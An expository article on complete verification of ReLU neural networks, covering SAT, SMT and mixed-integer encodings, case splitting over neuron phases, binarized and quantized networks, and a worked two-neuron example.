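# Symmetry and case splitting in the complete verification of neural networks

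## Complete verification as a satisfiability question

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network satisfies a stated property on every input in a given set, or finding an input in that set that violates it. Testing can find violations but cannot prove that there are none. The developers of an aircraft collision-avoidance system tested it on 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) objected in *Reluplex* that, for a network with continuous inputs, such testing cannot rule out faulty behaviour between the tested inputs.

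Verification can only check properties that someone has written down in mathematics. Nobody has a formula for what makes a picture a picture of a dog, and Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, adds that anyone who had one would probably not need the network. People can write down narrower properties, for example that a small change to a picture should not change its label. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, expresses all such properties as a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs.

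### Networks and queries

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a vector x from the layer before, computes z = Wx + b with a weight matrix W and a constant vector b, and then applies an activation function to each entry of z. In a ReLU network, this function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer usually has no activation function. Each entry of a layer is called a neuron. Verification starts after training, so W and b are known constants.

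A verification query consists of a network f, a region X of allowed inputs, and a set Y of outputs that would break the property. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis et al., 2026) defines the query as the question of whether some x in X has f(x) in Y, where linear constraints typically describe both sets. The query is satisfiable (SAT) if such an x, called a counterexample, exists. Otherwise it is unsatisfiable (UNSAT), and the property holds.

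A SAT answer is easy to check by running the network once on an input that satisfies the query. *Learning to Split* (2025) has a small example with the network f(x1, x2) = −ReLU(2·x1) + ReLU(x1 − x2), where x1 lies between −1 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 1, and the query is whether f can be −0.5 or lower. The input (0.3, 0.7) shows that it can, because the first neuron outputs 0.6 and the second 0, so f is −0.6. An UNSAT answer comes with no such input to check, since it is a claim about infinitely many inputs.

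Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other property. A network is δ-locally robust at an input x0 if it gives the same label to every input whose entries each differ from those of x0 by at most δ, where δ is a small number. The region X is a small box around x0, and Y contains every output that corresponds to a different label. At one input of a collision-avoidance network, Katz and colleagues found counterexamples for δ = 0.1, 0.075 and 0.05 and proved that there are none for δ = 0.025 and 0.01. The largest δ for which the network is robust at that input is therefore between 0.025 and 0.05.

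That network belongs to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which 45 ReLU networks totaling less than 3 MB replace a lookup table of over 2 GB. Each network takes five numbers about the aircraft and an intruder, such as their distance and speeds, and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to either side. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. One of the rules that Katz and colleagues checked concerns slow, distant intruders. If the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at 60 feet per second or less, while the aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, then the score for "clear of conflict" must not exceed 1,500. The corresponding query is whether any input within those limits produces a score above 1,500.

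### What a verifier may answer

A verifier is sound if a counterexample exists whenever it reports SAT and none exists whenever it reports UNSAT. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reports SAT or UNSAT. Katz and colleagues proved that the Reluplex procedure is sound and complete.

Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete. They replace the network's exact set of outputs with an over-approximation, a simpler and larger set that contains all the real outputs. If nothing in the larger set violates the property, the verifier has proved that the property holds. If some point does violate it, that point may be a real output or an artefact of the approximation, and a verifier that cannot tell which can only return "unknown".

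Completeness guarantees an answer in finite time, which may still be far too long. Reluplex timed out on 4 of the 45 networks for the distant-intruder rule. At VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for these tools, the organisers stop every run after a set time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the scoring in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A timeout or an "unknown" scores zero points, a correct answer scores 10, and a wrong answer scores −150.

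Soundness proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, and Katz and colleagues conceded that their floating-point implementation did not guarantee soundness. Rounding also makes it less clear what counts as a counterexample. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted inputs that met the constraints only within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the query, because loosening the constraints can make an UNSAT query SAT. In the 2026 edition, the input has to meet its constraints exactly. A counterexample whose outputs meet their constraints only to within 0.0001 still earns its points, but it no longer counts as evidence against a tool that answered UNSAT.

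### Phases, patterns and linear programs

ReLU consists of two linear pieces. A neuron is active when z is positive, where it outputs z, and inactive when z is negative, where it outputs zero. (At z = 0 the two pieces agree.) Whether the neuron is active or inactive is called its phase. Suppose a verifier has shown that z stays between l and u for every allowed input. The neuron is stable if its phase is the same across the whole region, which is active if l ≥ 0 and inactive if u ≤ 0. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, though tighter bounds may later show that it is stable.

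An activation pattern is one choice of phase for every ReLU neuron in the network. Under a fixed pattern, a neuron with pre-activation z and output h must satisfy h = z and z ≥ 0 if it is active, or h = 0 and z ≤ 0 if it is inactive. Each layer is then an affine function, so the whole network is too. If linear inequalities also describe X and Y, the remaining problem is whether a set of linear equations and inequalities has a solution. This is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

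This gives a crude complete verifier, which solves one linear program for each pattern and reports SAT if any of the programs has a solution and UNSAT if none has. The completeness proof of Katz and colleagues uses the same idea. It splits every ReLU into its two phases and runs the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, on each resulting case.

Verification is difficult because there can be so many cases. Each neuron has two phases, so n neurons allow up to 2^n patterns. For an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 ReLU neurons, this limit is about 2 × 10^90. Stable neurons reduce the exponent to the number of unstable ones. The count can be lower still because some patterns match no input. For example, ReLU(x) cannot be inactive while ReLU(x − 1) is active, since no x is both below 0 and above 1.

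Practical verifiers are designed to avoid checking most of the list. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a common scheme. The verifier first solves a linear program that leaves out the exact ReLU behaviour. If this easier problem has no solution, the query is UNSAT. If it has a solution that satisfies every ReLU constraint, the query is SAT. Otherwise the verifier makes a case split. It picks one neuron, divides the query in two, one for each phase of that neuron, and repeats the procedure on both.

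### A toy network that needs case splits

Let the inputs x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, and let the network have two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = h1 + h2

The property is that y stays below 2.5, so the query is whether some input gives y ≥ 2.5. The true maximum of y is 2, so the query is UNSAT, but bounds that are quick to compute are not enough to prove it.

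Interval bounds take the least computation. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so both neurons are unstable, each outputs a value between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. The calculation bounds h1 and h2 separately, but h1 reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1) and h2 only at (1, −1), so they never reach 2 together.

The triangle relaxation does better. On a graph with z along the bottom and h up the side, ReLU is a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains this line is the triangle with those three corners, and three linear inequalities describe it:

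h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

A solver can replace the exact ReLU with these inequalities in a linear program. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), for example, uses this convex hull for unstable neurons and switches to exact ReLU constraints or splitting when the relaxation is inconclusive.

In the toy network l = −2 and u = 2, so the third inequality becomes h ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding it up for the two neurons gives

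y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The x2 terms cancel, and the bound falls from 4 to 3, which is still above 2.5. No other use of the same triangles can give a bound below 3, because at the input (1, 0), where both neurons have z = 1, the triangles allow h1 = h2 = 1.5, which makes y = 3. The real neurons both output 1 there, so the real y is 2. A verifier using only this relaxation would have to return "unknown".

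Fixing the phases settles the matter. Two neurons allow four patterns, and here all four occur:

| h1 | h2 | Where the pattern holds | y equals | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| inactive | active | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

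No case gets to 2.5, so the query is UNSAT.

Reversing the sign of x2 turns the second row into the third, so only one of them needs to be calculated. This hardly matters with four cases, but it might matter a great deal with 2^300 if enough of them were copies of one another. Can the many cases of a complete verifier be reduced to a few in this way?

### Faster in practice, or tractable

A "yes" to that question could mean two different things. One is that verifiers become faster in practice, which they have already done without much help from symmetry. Katz and colleagues needed 394,517 seconds to prove the distant-intruder rule on 41 networks, an average of about 2.7 hours per network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports an ACAS Xu instance that six tools settled in 1.66 to 18.7 seconds. The comparison is rough because the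 hardware differs and the two figures may not concern the same rule, but the improvement is clearly large.

A class of queries is tractable if some algorithm answers every query in the class in time polynomial in the query's size. This is a stronger claim than benchmarks can establish, however good the times are. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) likewise says that the gains in the competitions are real but do not remove the worst case, in which a search that has to split s neurons may end up with 2^s cases.

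A claim that verification is tractable also has to state the class of problems it covers. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks in general is NP-complete, so hardly anyone expects a polynomial-time algorithm for all of them, and the claim has to be about a narrower class. Even a narrower class can be hard. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that verification stays NP-hard for a class in which the whole input is a single number whose base-4 digits are all 1 or 3.

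Symmetry can make a solver much faster without making a class of queries tractable. Suppose that symmetry let a solver discard all but one in every million cases, with no extra computation. A run that used to take a week would finish in under a second. But a million is only about 2^20, so a query with 2^300 cases would still have about 2^280 left. For symmetry to make a class of queries tractable in this way, the reduction factor has to grow with the network almost as fast as the number of cases does, so that the number of remaining cases is at most polynomial in the network's size.

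## How a ReLU network is encoded for a SAT-based solver

A SAT solver takes a formula over Boolean variables and looks for values, true or false, that make the formula true. Most solvers accept only conjunctive normal form (CNF), a list of clauses that must all hold. A clause consists of literals joined by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. For example, the clause p ∨ ¬q holds unless p is false and q is true.

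ReLU networks compute with real numbers, which a few Boolean variables cannot describe, so solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) also accept linear inequalities as literals. In the architecture Katz and colleagues describe, a SAT engine treats each inequality as a Boolean variable, and a theory solver checks whether the chosen inequalities can all be true at once.

### One phase variable per neuron

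Take a neuron with pre-activation z and output h. The encoding gives it one Boolean variable p, which is true if the neuron is active and false if it is inactive, and four clauses:

h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
¬p ∨ (h ≤ z)
p ∨ (h ≤ 0)

"If p, then q" means the same as ¬p ∨ q, so the last two lines require h ≤ z when p is true and h ≤ 0 when p is false.

Suppose p is true. Then h ≤ z and h ≥ z give h = z, and h ≥ 0 gives z ≥ 0. If p is false, h ≤ 0 and h ≥ 0 give h = 0, and h ≥ z gives z ≤ 0. These are exactly the constraints of the two phases. The encoding doesn't lose any behaviour either, because for every z the real output h = ReLU(z) satisfies the clauses with a suitable p. (At z = 0 both values of p work.)

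The query about the toy network, whether some input gives y ≥ 2.5, becomes:

−1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2, y = h1 + h2
y ≥ 2.5
h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ z1, ¬p1 ∨ (h1 ≤ z1), p1 ∨ (h1 ≤ 0)
h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ z2, ¬p2 ∨ (h2 ≤ z2), p2 ∨ (h2 ≤ 0)

The encoding has 16 clauses if each equation counts as one literal. Eight describe the two neurons, and the other eight are single literals for the four input bounds, the three equations and the condition on y.

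A network with n ReLU neurons needs n phase variables and 4n clauses, plus the linear equations between the layers and the constraints on inputs and outputs. The equations make up most of the formula because they contain all the weights, so the formula is about as long as a description of the network. Stable neurons make it shorter because the verifier can write h = z or h = 0 for them, as Albarghouthi explains.

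### Tseitin variables and one-hot phases

The phase variable is an instance of a general trick. Written as two cases, a ReLU is

(z ≥ 0 ∧ h = z) ∨ (z ≤ 0 ∧ h = 0),

which is not in CNF, because it has "and" inside "or". The distributive law can repair this, as when one multiplies out brackets in algebra: (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d) becomes the four clauses a ∨ c, a ∨ d, b ∨ c and b ∨ d. That is harmless for one neuron. But a disjunction of n such pairs turns into 2^n clauses, since each clause takes one literal from every pair.

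The Tseitin transformation avoids the growth by adding a new variable tᵢ for each pair aᵢ ∧ bᵢ. It uses the clauses ¬tᵢ ∨ aᵢ and ¬tᵢ ∨ bᵢ for each pair, plus a single clause t₁ ∨ … ∨ tₙ. This comes to 2n + 1 clauses, or 41 instead of 1,048,576 for n = 20. (The full version also makes tᵢ true whenever aᵢ and bᵢ both are, which adds n more clauses.) The new formula has a solution exactly when the old one does, and removing the new variables from any solution of the new formula gives a solution of the old one.

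For a ReLU, the transformation creates one variable for the active case, one for the inactive case, and a clause requiring at least one of them to be true. Since there are only two cases, the second variable can be the negation of the first, which leaves a single phase variable p.

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) presented a verifier called Planet that keeps both variables for each ReLU. If a stands for "active" and b for "inactive", the clauses a ∨ b and ¬a ∨ ¬b make exactly one of them true. This is called a one-hot encoding. Planet's Boolean formula initially contains only such clauses about phases. The arithmetic is in a separate linear program, and Planet adds the constraints of each phase to it when the SAT solver selects that phase.

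For ReLU neurons the extra variable is redundant, but Planet also handles MaxPool neurons, which output the largest of their inputs. A MaxPool neuron with k inputs has k phases, one for each input that could be the largest. It needs k variables, one clause to make at least one of them true, and k(k − 1)/2 clauses to prevent any two from both being true. One network Ehlers verified classifies handwritten digits and has 48 MaxPool neurons with 16 inputs each and 18 ReLU neurons. By this count, its one-hot formula has 804 variables and 5,844 clauses for 16^48 × 2^18 = 2^210 possible phase combinations.

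### The claim that there are 2^n CNF formulas

Some teaching material gives a very different size for these encodings. According to *Neural Network Decomposition*, a set of online notes, the SAT encoding of a network with n ReLU neurons generates 2^n CNF formulas. *SMT and MILP Solvers for Verification*, from the same site, argues for this and concludes that the CNF has O(2^n) clauses. If that were right, the formula for an ACAS Xu network would be too large to store.

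The claim seems to come from a survey, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). *Neural Network Decomposition* quotes a "survey paper" on how to separate a neuron into two nodes, and the quoted words appear in that survey. The survey also contains the sentence about size, that the encoding creates "a disjunction of 2^n conjunctive normal form (CNF) formulas", but cites no source for it.

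The survey illustrates the sentence with a network of four ReLU neurons, for which it counts 16 formulas. But the encoding it prints for this network has only four disjunctions, one per neuron, joined by "and". Expanding this conjunction into a single disjunction gives the 16 formulas.

Write Aᵢ for the active-phase constraints of neuron i, Iᵢ for the inactive-phase constraints, and L for everything else in the query. The encoding is

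L ∧ (A1 ∨ I1) ∧ (A2 ∨ I2) ∧ … ∧ (An ∨ In),

and each new neuron adds one bracket. For n = 2, multiplying out gives

(L ∧ A1 ∧ A2) ∨ (L ∧ A1 ∧ I2) ∨ (L ∧ I1 ∧ A2) ∨ (L ∧ I1 ∧ I2).

These are the four activation patterns of the toy network, and a network with n neurons has 2^n patterns. Each bracket is a CNF formula, so the survey's sentence is true of this second form, but a disjunction of CNF formulas is not in CNF, and no solver needs it as input. The disjunction lists the linear programs that the crude verifier would solve one by one.

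The table counts both forms, excluding L. An active or inactive phase adds two constraints in the multiplied-out form, for example h = z and z ≥ 0 for the active phase.

| ReLU neurons | Phase variables | Clauses with phase variables | Formulas after multiplying out | Phase constraints in those formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 128 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 1,048,576 | 41,943,040 |
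| 300 | 300 | 1,200 | about 2 × 10^90 | about 1.2 × 10^93 |

The survey's example happens to use n = 4, the only size at which 4n and 2^n are equal (both are 16). A table elsewhere on the page in *SMT and MILP Solvers for Verification* correctly lists O(n) disjunctions for SAT and SMT encodings.

The sentence about 2^n formulas may be a distorted version of a correct claim about the solver's search. Katz and colleagues wrote that if a verifier encodes ReLUs as disjunctions, the solver may in the worst case split the problem into 2^n sub-problems. *Neural Network Decomposition* also confuses formula length with search when it puts the practical limit of SAT encodings at about 20 ReLU neurons. Katz and colleagues report that earlier tools managed only 10 to 20 hidden neurons, but a formula with 80 neuron clauses is tiny, so its length cannot have been the obstacle.

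Using symmetry to shorten the formula therefore gains little. Any reduction from 2^n cases to a manageable number has to come from the search.

### Big-M constraints

Many verifiers use mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) instead of SAT. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. It has no "or", so a variable that can only be 0 or 1 has to do the same job. Suppose z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, and let p be 0 or 1. The big-M encoding of the neuron is

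h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ z − l(1 − p)
h ≤ u·p

With p = 1, the last two lines become h ≤ z and h ≤ u, so h = z. With p = 0, they become h ≤ z − l and h ≤ 0, so h = 0. The condition h ≤ z − l then holds because z is never below l. The name comes from versions that use one large constant M in place of both −l and u.

The big-M encoding is nearly the same as the disjunctive encoding, which uses clauses. It has one binary variable and four constraints per neuron, and the same 2^n combinations of values. Neither encoding lists the branches, although *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* credits big-M with solving the problem of too many branches. Katz and colleagues saw similar blow-ups when they gave networks to mixed-integer solvers.

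The two encodings differ in what the solver knows while p is still open. In the clause form, an undecided p leaves only h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, so h has no upper bound at all. A mixed-integer solver can temporarily let p be any number between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. The last two lines then require p ≥ h/u and p ≤ (z − l − h)/(−l). Some p satisfies both only if

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

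which is the upper side of the triangle relaxation. At the input (1, 0) of the toy network, for instance, p = 0.75 for both neurons allows h1 = h2 = 1.5 and therefore y = 3, the same bound as before.

The tightness of this bound depends on l and u. If M is set to 100 for both neurons without computing bounds, the relaxed program allows h1 = h2 = 50.5 at the same input, and y can reach 101. An M that is too small is worse, because it makes the encoding wrong. The survey requires only that M exceed the largest possible z, but M must also be at least −l. Suppose z ranges from −3 to 2 and M = 2.5. At z = −3, the active case requires h ≤ −3 and the inactive case requires h ≤ −0.5, while h must be at least 0. The program then has no solution for a valid input, and the verifier could report UNSAT for a query that has a counterexample.

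An SMT solver can also use the triangle, by adding its three inequalities as clauses with one literal each. They do not change the set of solutions, but they can greatly affect the running time. Ehlers tested this on 500 queries about a small network that predicts vehicle collisions, with a one-hour limit per query. Without the extra constraints, the commercial MILP solver Gurobi and the SMT solver Yices were both too slow for practical use. Adding them made Yices much faster, though still slower than Planet, and moved Gurobi from the slowest of the five set-ups to the fastest, slightly ahead of Planet on most queries.

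The length of an encoding does not reliably indicate how hard it is to solve. The constraints h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0 describe a ReLU exactly without a case variable, because the product is zero only if h = 0 or h = z. But the last constraint is quadratic and nonconvex, and *SMT and MILP Solvers for Verification* points out that the resulting problems are still NP-hard.

### Binarized networks as counting problems

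Binarized neural networks can be encoded without real arithmetic. Every weight is 1 or −1 and every hidden neuron has only two possible outputs, which also makes these networks small and fast enough for phones and embedded devices. In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues translated them into CNF using only Boolean variables.

A binarized neuron adds up its weighted inputs, rescales the sum with constants fixed in training, and outputs 1 if the result is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. The weighted inputs are all 1 or −1, so their sum is an integer, and the bias and rescaling determine which integer the sum has to reach. In one example from the paper, a neuron has two inputs with weights 1 and −1. After the rescaling, it outputs 1 exactly if x1 − x2 ≥ −1.27, which is the same as x1 − x2 ≥ −1 because x1 − x2 is an integer.

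The next step replaces each input x, which is 1 or −1, by a Boolean b with x = 2b − 1, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. The condition becomes b1 − b2 ≥ −0.5. Since ¬b2 has the value 1 − b2, this is the same as b1 + ¬b2 ≥ 0.5, so the neuron outputs 1 exactly if at least one of the literals b1 and ¬b2 is true. In general, each neuron becomes a condition of the form

v is true if and only if at least k of the literals l1, …, ln are true.

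The right-hand side is a cardinality constraint. If the verifier writes it in CNF without auxiliary variables, it needs a clause for every set of n − k + 1 literals, because each of these sets must contain a true literal. Requiring at least 50 of 100 literals to be true takes about 10^29 clauses, and no CNF over the same variables is shorter, so the encoding needs auxiliary variables to avoid this growth.

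Narodytska and colleagues used sequential counters, which go through the literals in order and keep partial counts. The variable r(i, j) means that at least j of the first i literals are true. It is true if r(i − 1, j) is true, or if lᵢ and r(i − 1, j − 1) are both true. This rule takes four short clauses for each pair i and j, so requiring at least 50 of 100 literals to be true takes about 5,000 variables and 20,000 clauses.

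Cardinality networks sort the literals instead of counting them. Each comparator in the network takes two literals a and b and outputs a ∨ b and a ∧ b, which moves a true value ahead of a false one. After enough comparators, all the true values come first, so the k-th output is true exactly when at least k of the input literals are true. For a threshold c, the construction can leave out the parts that only affect later outputs, and it needs O(n log² c) clauses, while a sequential counter needs a number proportional to n·c. With n = 1,000 and c = 500, n log² c is about 80,000 and n·c is 500,000, before constant factors.

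Even compact encodings produce large formulas for a whole network. Narodytska and colleagues tested networks with 500 neurons in their four internal layers, and the formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. The largest had about 3 million variables and 12 million clauses. A SAT solver still did better than an integer programming solver, whose much shorter encoding kept each neuron as a linear condition. On 200 images of handwritten digits, with the smallest perturbation and 300 seconds per image, the SAT solver settled 180 cases and the integer programming solver settled 130.

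Counting counterexamples requires more care with auxiliary variables, because one that can be either true or false for the same input would make that input count twice. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) estimated how many inputs violate a property, such as how many slightly altered images a network misclassifies. To avoid double counting, their method counts only the distinct values of chosen variables such as the inputs, and they proved that their encodings preserve this count. The encodings grow linearly with the size of the network, and their tool solved 97.1% of 1,056 formulas within 24 hours each.

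### Bit-level arithmetic for quantized networks

Quantized networks are a middle case. Their weights and activations are small integers, often 8-bit. Albarghouthi mentions work that verifies networks at the bit level, using propositional logic instead of real arithmetic. Each number is represented by a row of Boolean variables, and the encoding copies the circuits that a processor uses.

An adder handles one bit position at a time. It takes a bit from each number and a carry bit, and produces a sum bit and a new carry. The sum bit is true if an odd number of the three inputs are true, which takes eight clauses to encode. The carry is true if at least two of them are, which takes six. To multiply by a known weight, the circuit adds shifted copies of the input, one for each 1 in the weight's binary form.

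The ReLU is easy to encode in bits. In the usual representation of signed integers, the leading bit s of z is true when z is negative, so each output bit is true exactly when the corresponding bit of z is true and s is false. The phase variable is the negation of s, which the arithmetic already produces, so it needs no extra encoding.

Most of the clauses come from the sums. A neuron with 100 inputs, 8-bit weights and 24-bit sums may need up to 800 additions, each with 24 positions and 14 clauses per position, for a total of about 270,000 clauses. The phase-variable form encodes the same neuron with four clauses and one linear equation. However, the bit-level formula can reproduce the machine's integer arithmetic exactly, so a proof about the formula is also a proof about the network as it runs. A proof about the real-number encoding may not hold for the running network because of rounding.

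### Native constraints and certified answers

A solver can also avoid the clauses by treating each neuron as a single constraint. Reluplex does this with a built-in constraint, ReLU(z, h). The whole query is then one conjunction without phase variables, and the solver splits a neuron into cases only when it needs to.

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used this approach for binarized networks. Their solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, stores each neuron as a single cardinality condition and tracks how many of its literals are true and how many are undecided. Whenever a literal gets a value, the solver updates these counts and checks whether it can infer anything from them.

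One example is a neuron x4 that is true if and only if at least two of x1, ¬x2 and x3 are true. This condition takes six clauses in CNF but only one line in the solver's input file. If x4 is false, at most one of the three literals can be true, so when the solver tries x3 = true, x1 must be false and x2 must be true. The solver generates a clause for such a step only if it later needs the clause to explain a contradiction. In this example, it generates two, ¬x1 ∨ ¬x3 and x2 ∨ ¬x3.

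Yang and colleagues say that the alternative CNF encoding needs O(n) variables and clauses for a neuron with n inputs, and that a network with a few hundred neurons can easily need millions of both. The O(n) figure is too low for sequential counters, whose size grows with n² when the threshold is about n/2.

The solver is also meant to give answers that others can check, because verification tools have repeatedly given wrong answers in competitions. Whenever it reports UNSAT, it writes a proof, and a separate, formally verified program checks each step. The comparison ran the same queries on CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver that received them as CNF, and on RoundingSat, which works with linear inequalities over Boolean variables. All 125 queries are UNSAT, and each solver and each checker had 500 seconds per query.

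| Encoding | Solver | Solved | Solved and proof checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNF | CaDiCaL | 77 | 77 |
| Linear inequalities over Booleans | RoundingSat | 123 | 67 |
| Native constraints | CryptoMiniSat-BNN | 125 | 124 |

On the queries that both could solve, the native solver was on average 26 times faster than CaDiCaL and 3 times faster than RoundingSat. Some of this may come from differences between the solvers rather than the encoding. But MiniSatCS, an older solver that supports native constraints but doesn't produce proofs, took only about twice as long as the new one, which suggests that native constraints account for much of the speedup over CNF.

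The auxiliary variables caused the most difficulty when Yang and colleagues counted counterexamples. A certificate for a count must list the values of all variables in the solutions it relies on, including the auxiliary ones, of which the CNF versions have a very large number. The CNF tools produced fully checked counts for 41 of 960 queries, while the native tools did so for 827.

Native constraints need new solver code, which can contain bugs. Yang and colleagues found one in their own solver while building the checker. When the solver rewrote a constraint whose output was false, it failed to update which literals it was watching, and so drew false conclusions. They say the bug would have been hard to find with ordinary testing.

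The choice of encoding also affects how easily a solver can detect symmetry. Swapping two literals does not change the condition "at least k of n literals are true", but a sequential counter counts the literals in a fixed order, so after the swap its partial counts refer to different sets of literals. A program that looks for symmetries by comparing clauses can then miss one that is obvious in the native constraint.

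## How solvers split cases over neuron phases

A solver can fix neuron phases one at a time and stop as soon as the phases fixed so far rule out a counterexample, so it does not have to check every activation pattern separately. If 10 fixed phases in a network with 300 ReLU neurons contradict the query, the solver can discard all 2^290 patterns that contain them without fixing the phases of the other 290 neurons.

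### The DPLL(T) loop

In SMT solvers, this search usually takes the form of a loop called DPLL(T). DPLL stands for Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who developed the Boolean part around 1960, and T stands for a theory, which here is linear arithmetic. For a ReLU network, the loop has six steps:

1. Choose a phase. The SAT engine picks an open phase variable and gives it a value, such as p1 = false for "neuron 1 is inactive". Such a choice is a decision.
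2. Propagate. If all literals of a clause but one are false, the last one has to be true. With p1 false, the clause p1 ∨ (h1 ≤ 0) forces h1 ≤ 0.
3. Tighten bounds. The new inequality can narrow the ranges of other neurons. If one of them becomes stable, the solver sets its phase without a split.
4. Call the theory solver. If the linear constraints collected so far can all hold together, and the solution also satisfies every ReLU, the query is SAT. If the solution violates some ReLU, the solver returns to step 1.
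5. Learn a conflict clause. If the constraints cannot all hold, the theory solver returns a subset of them that is already contradictory. The solver works out which phases put those constraints there and adds a clause that forbids this combination.
6. Backtrack. The solver undoes decisions until the new clause has exactly one open literal, which step 2 then makes true. If a contradiction does not depend on any decision, the query is UNSAT.

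Steps 5 and 6 distinguish conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) from the original DPLL search, which went back to the last decision and tried the other value. Suppose a solver has decided neurons 1 to 10 in order and reaches a contradiction that involves only neuron 2 being inactive and neuron 10 being active. It learns the clause p2 ∨ ¬p10, jumps back to just after it decided neuron 2, and sets neuron 10 to inactive. Without the clause, it might rediscover the same contradiction for each of the 2^7 = 128 phase combinations of neurons 3 to 9.

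A clause with k phase literals excludes one in 2^k of all patterns, so shorter clauses exclude more. Their length depends on the explanation that the theory solver finds. When a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives a false statement such as 2.5 ≤ 2, and the explanation should include only the inequalities with nonzero weight in that sum.

### The search tree of the toy network

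The toy network has h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = h1 + h2, and the query is whether y can reach 2.5. If the solver also has the triangle inequalities for both neurons, the first linear program allows y = 3, so the solver has to split.

The solver first decides that h1 is inactive. Propagation gives h1 = 0, and since h2 is at most 2, y is at most 2. This contradicts y ≥ 2.5, so the solver closes the case without deciding the phase of h2. The contradiction depends only on the decision that h1 is inactive, so the solver learns a clause with the single literal p1, which means "h1 is active".

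The solver backtracks, and the new clause forces h1 = x1 + x2. With the triangle for h2, the bound becomes

y ≤ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3.

This is no better than before. At the input (1, 1), the linear program allows h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, although the real h2 is 0 there, so the solver must split h2 too. If h2 is inactive, y = x1 + x2 is at most 2, which is another contradiction, and the solver learns "h2 is active". Both phases now follow from learned clauses, and y = 2·x1 is again at most 2. There is no decision left to undo, so the query is UNSAT.

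| Fixed phases | Upper bound on y | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | split h1 |
| h1 inactive | 2 | closes |
| h1 active | 3 | split h2 |
| h1 active, h2 inactive | 2 | closes |
| h1 active, h2 active | 2 | closes |

The tree has three leaves, one fewer than the crude verifier's four patterns. The triangle inequalities let the solver close the first case early. Without them, the tree would have all four leaves.

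### Reluplex and Planet

Reluplex, the 2017 procedure of Katz and colleagues, postpones splits. It builds on the simplex method, which adjusts the values of the variables until all linear constraints hold. Reluplex at first lets the input z and the output h of a neuron vary independently. If it arrives at z = −1 and h = 2, for example, the ReLU constraint fails, and Reluplex repairs it by changing h to 0 or z to 2. The repair may break a linear constraint, which further simplex steps must then fix. Reluplex splits a neuron into its two phases only when that neuron has needed repair more than a set number of times.

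In Ehlers's Planet, where the SAT solver chooses the phases, the linear program also contains triangles for the neurons that are still open. If the program has no solution, Planet looks for a small set of phases that is enough to rule one out and passes it to the SAT solver as a conflict clause. Planet can close a case long before all neurons have a phase, as in the first branch of the toy network.

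Some competitive verifiers still use DPLL(T). NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, combines CDCL with a theory solver that over-approximates the network's behaviour. It came second in VNN-COMP 2025 and fourth in 2026.

### Branch and bound on GPUs

The search in the highest-ranked verifiers is mostly described as branch and bound. These verifiers keep a list of open subproblems, compute a bound for each, such as an upper bound on y, and split those that the bound cannot close. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats SMT-based verifiers as instances of the same scheme. Basic branch and bound learns no clauses, so closing one subproblem does not help with any other, but some newer versions add learned constraints.

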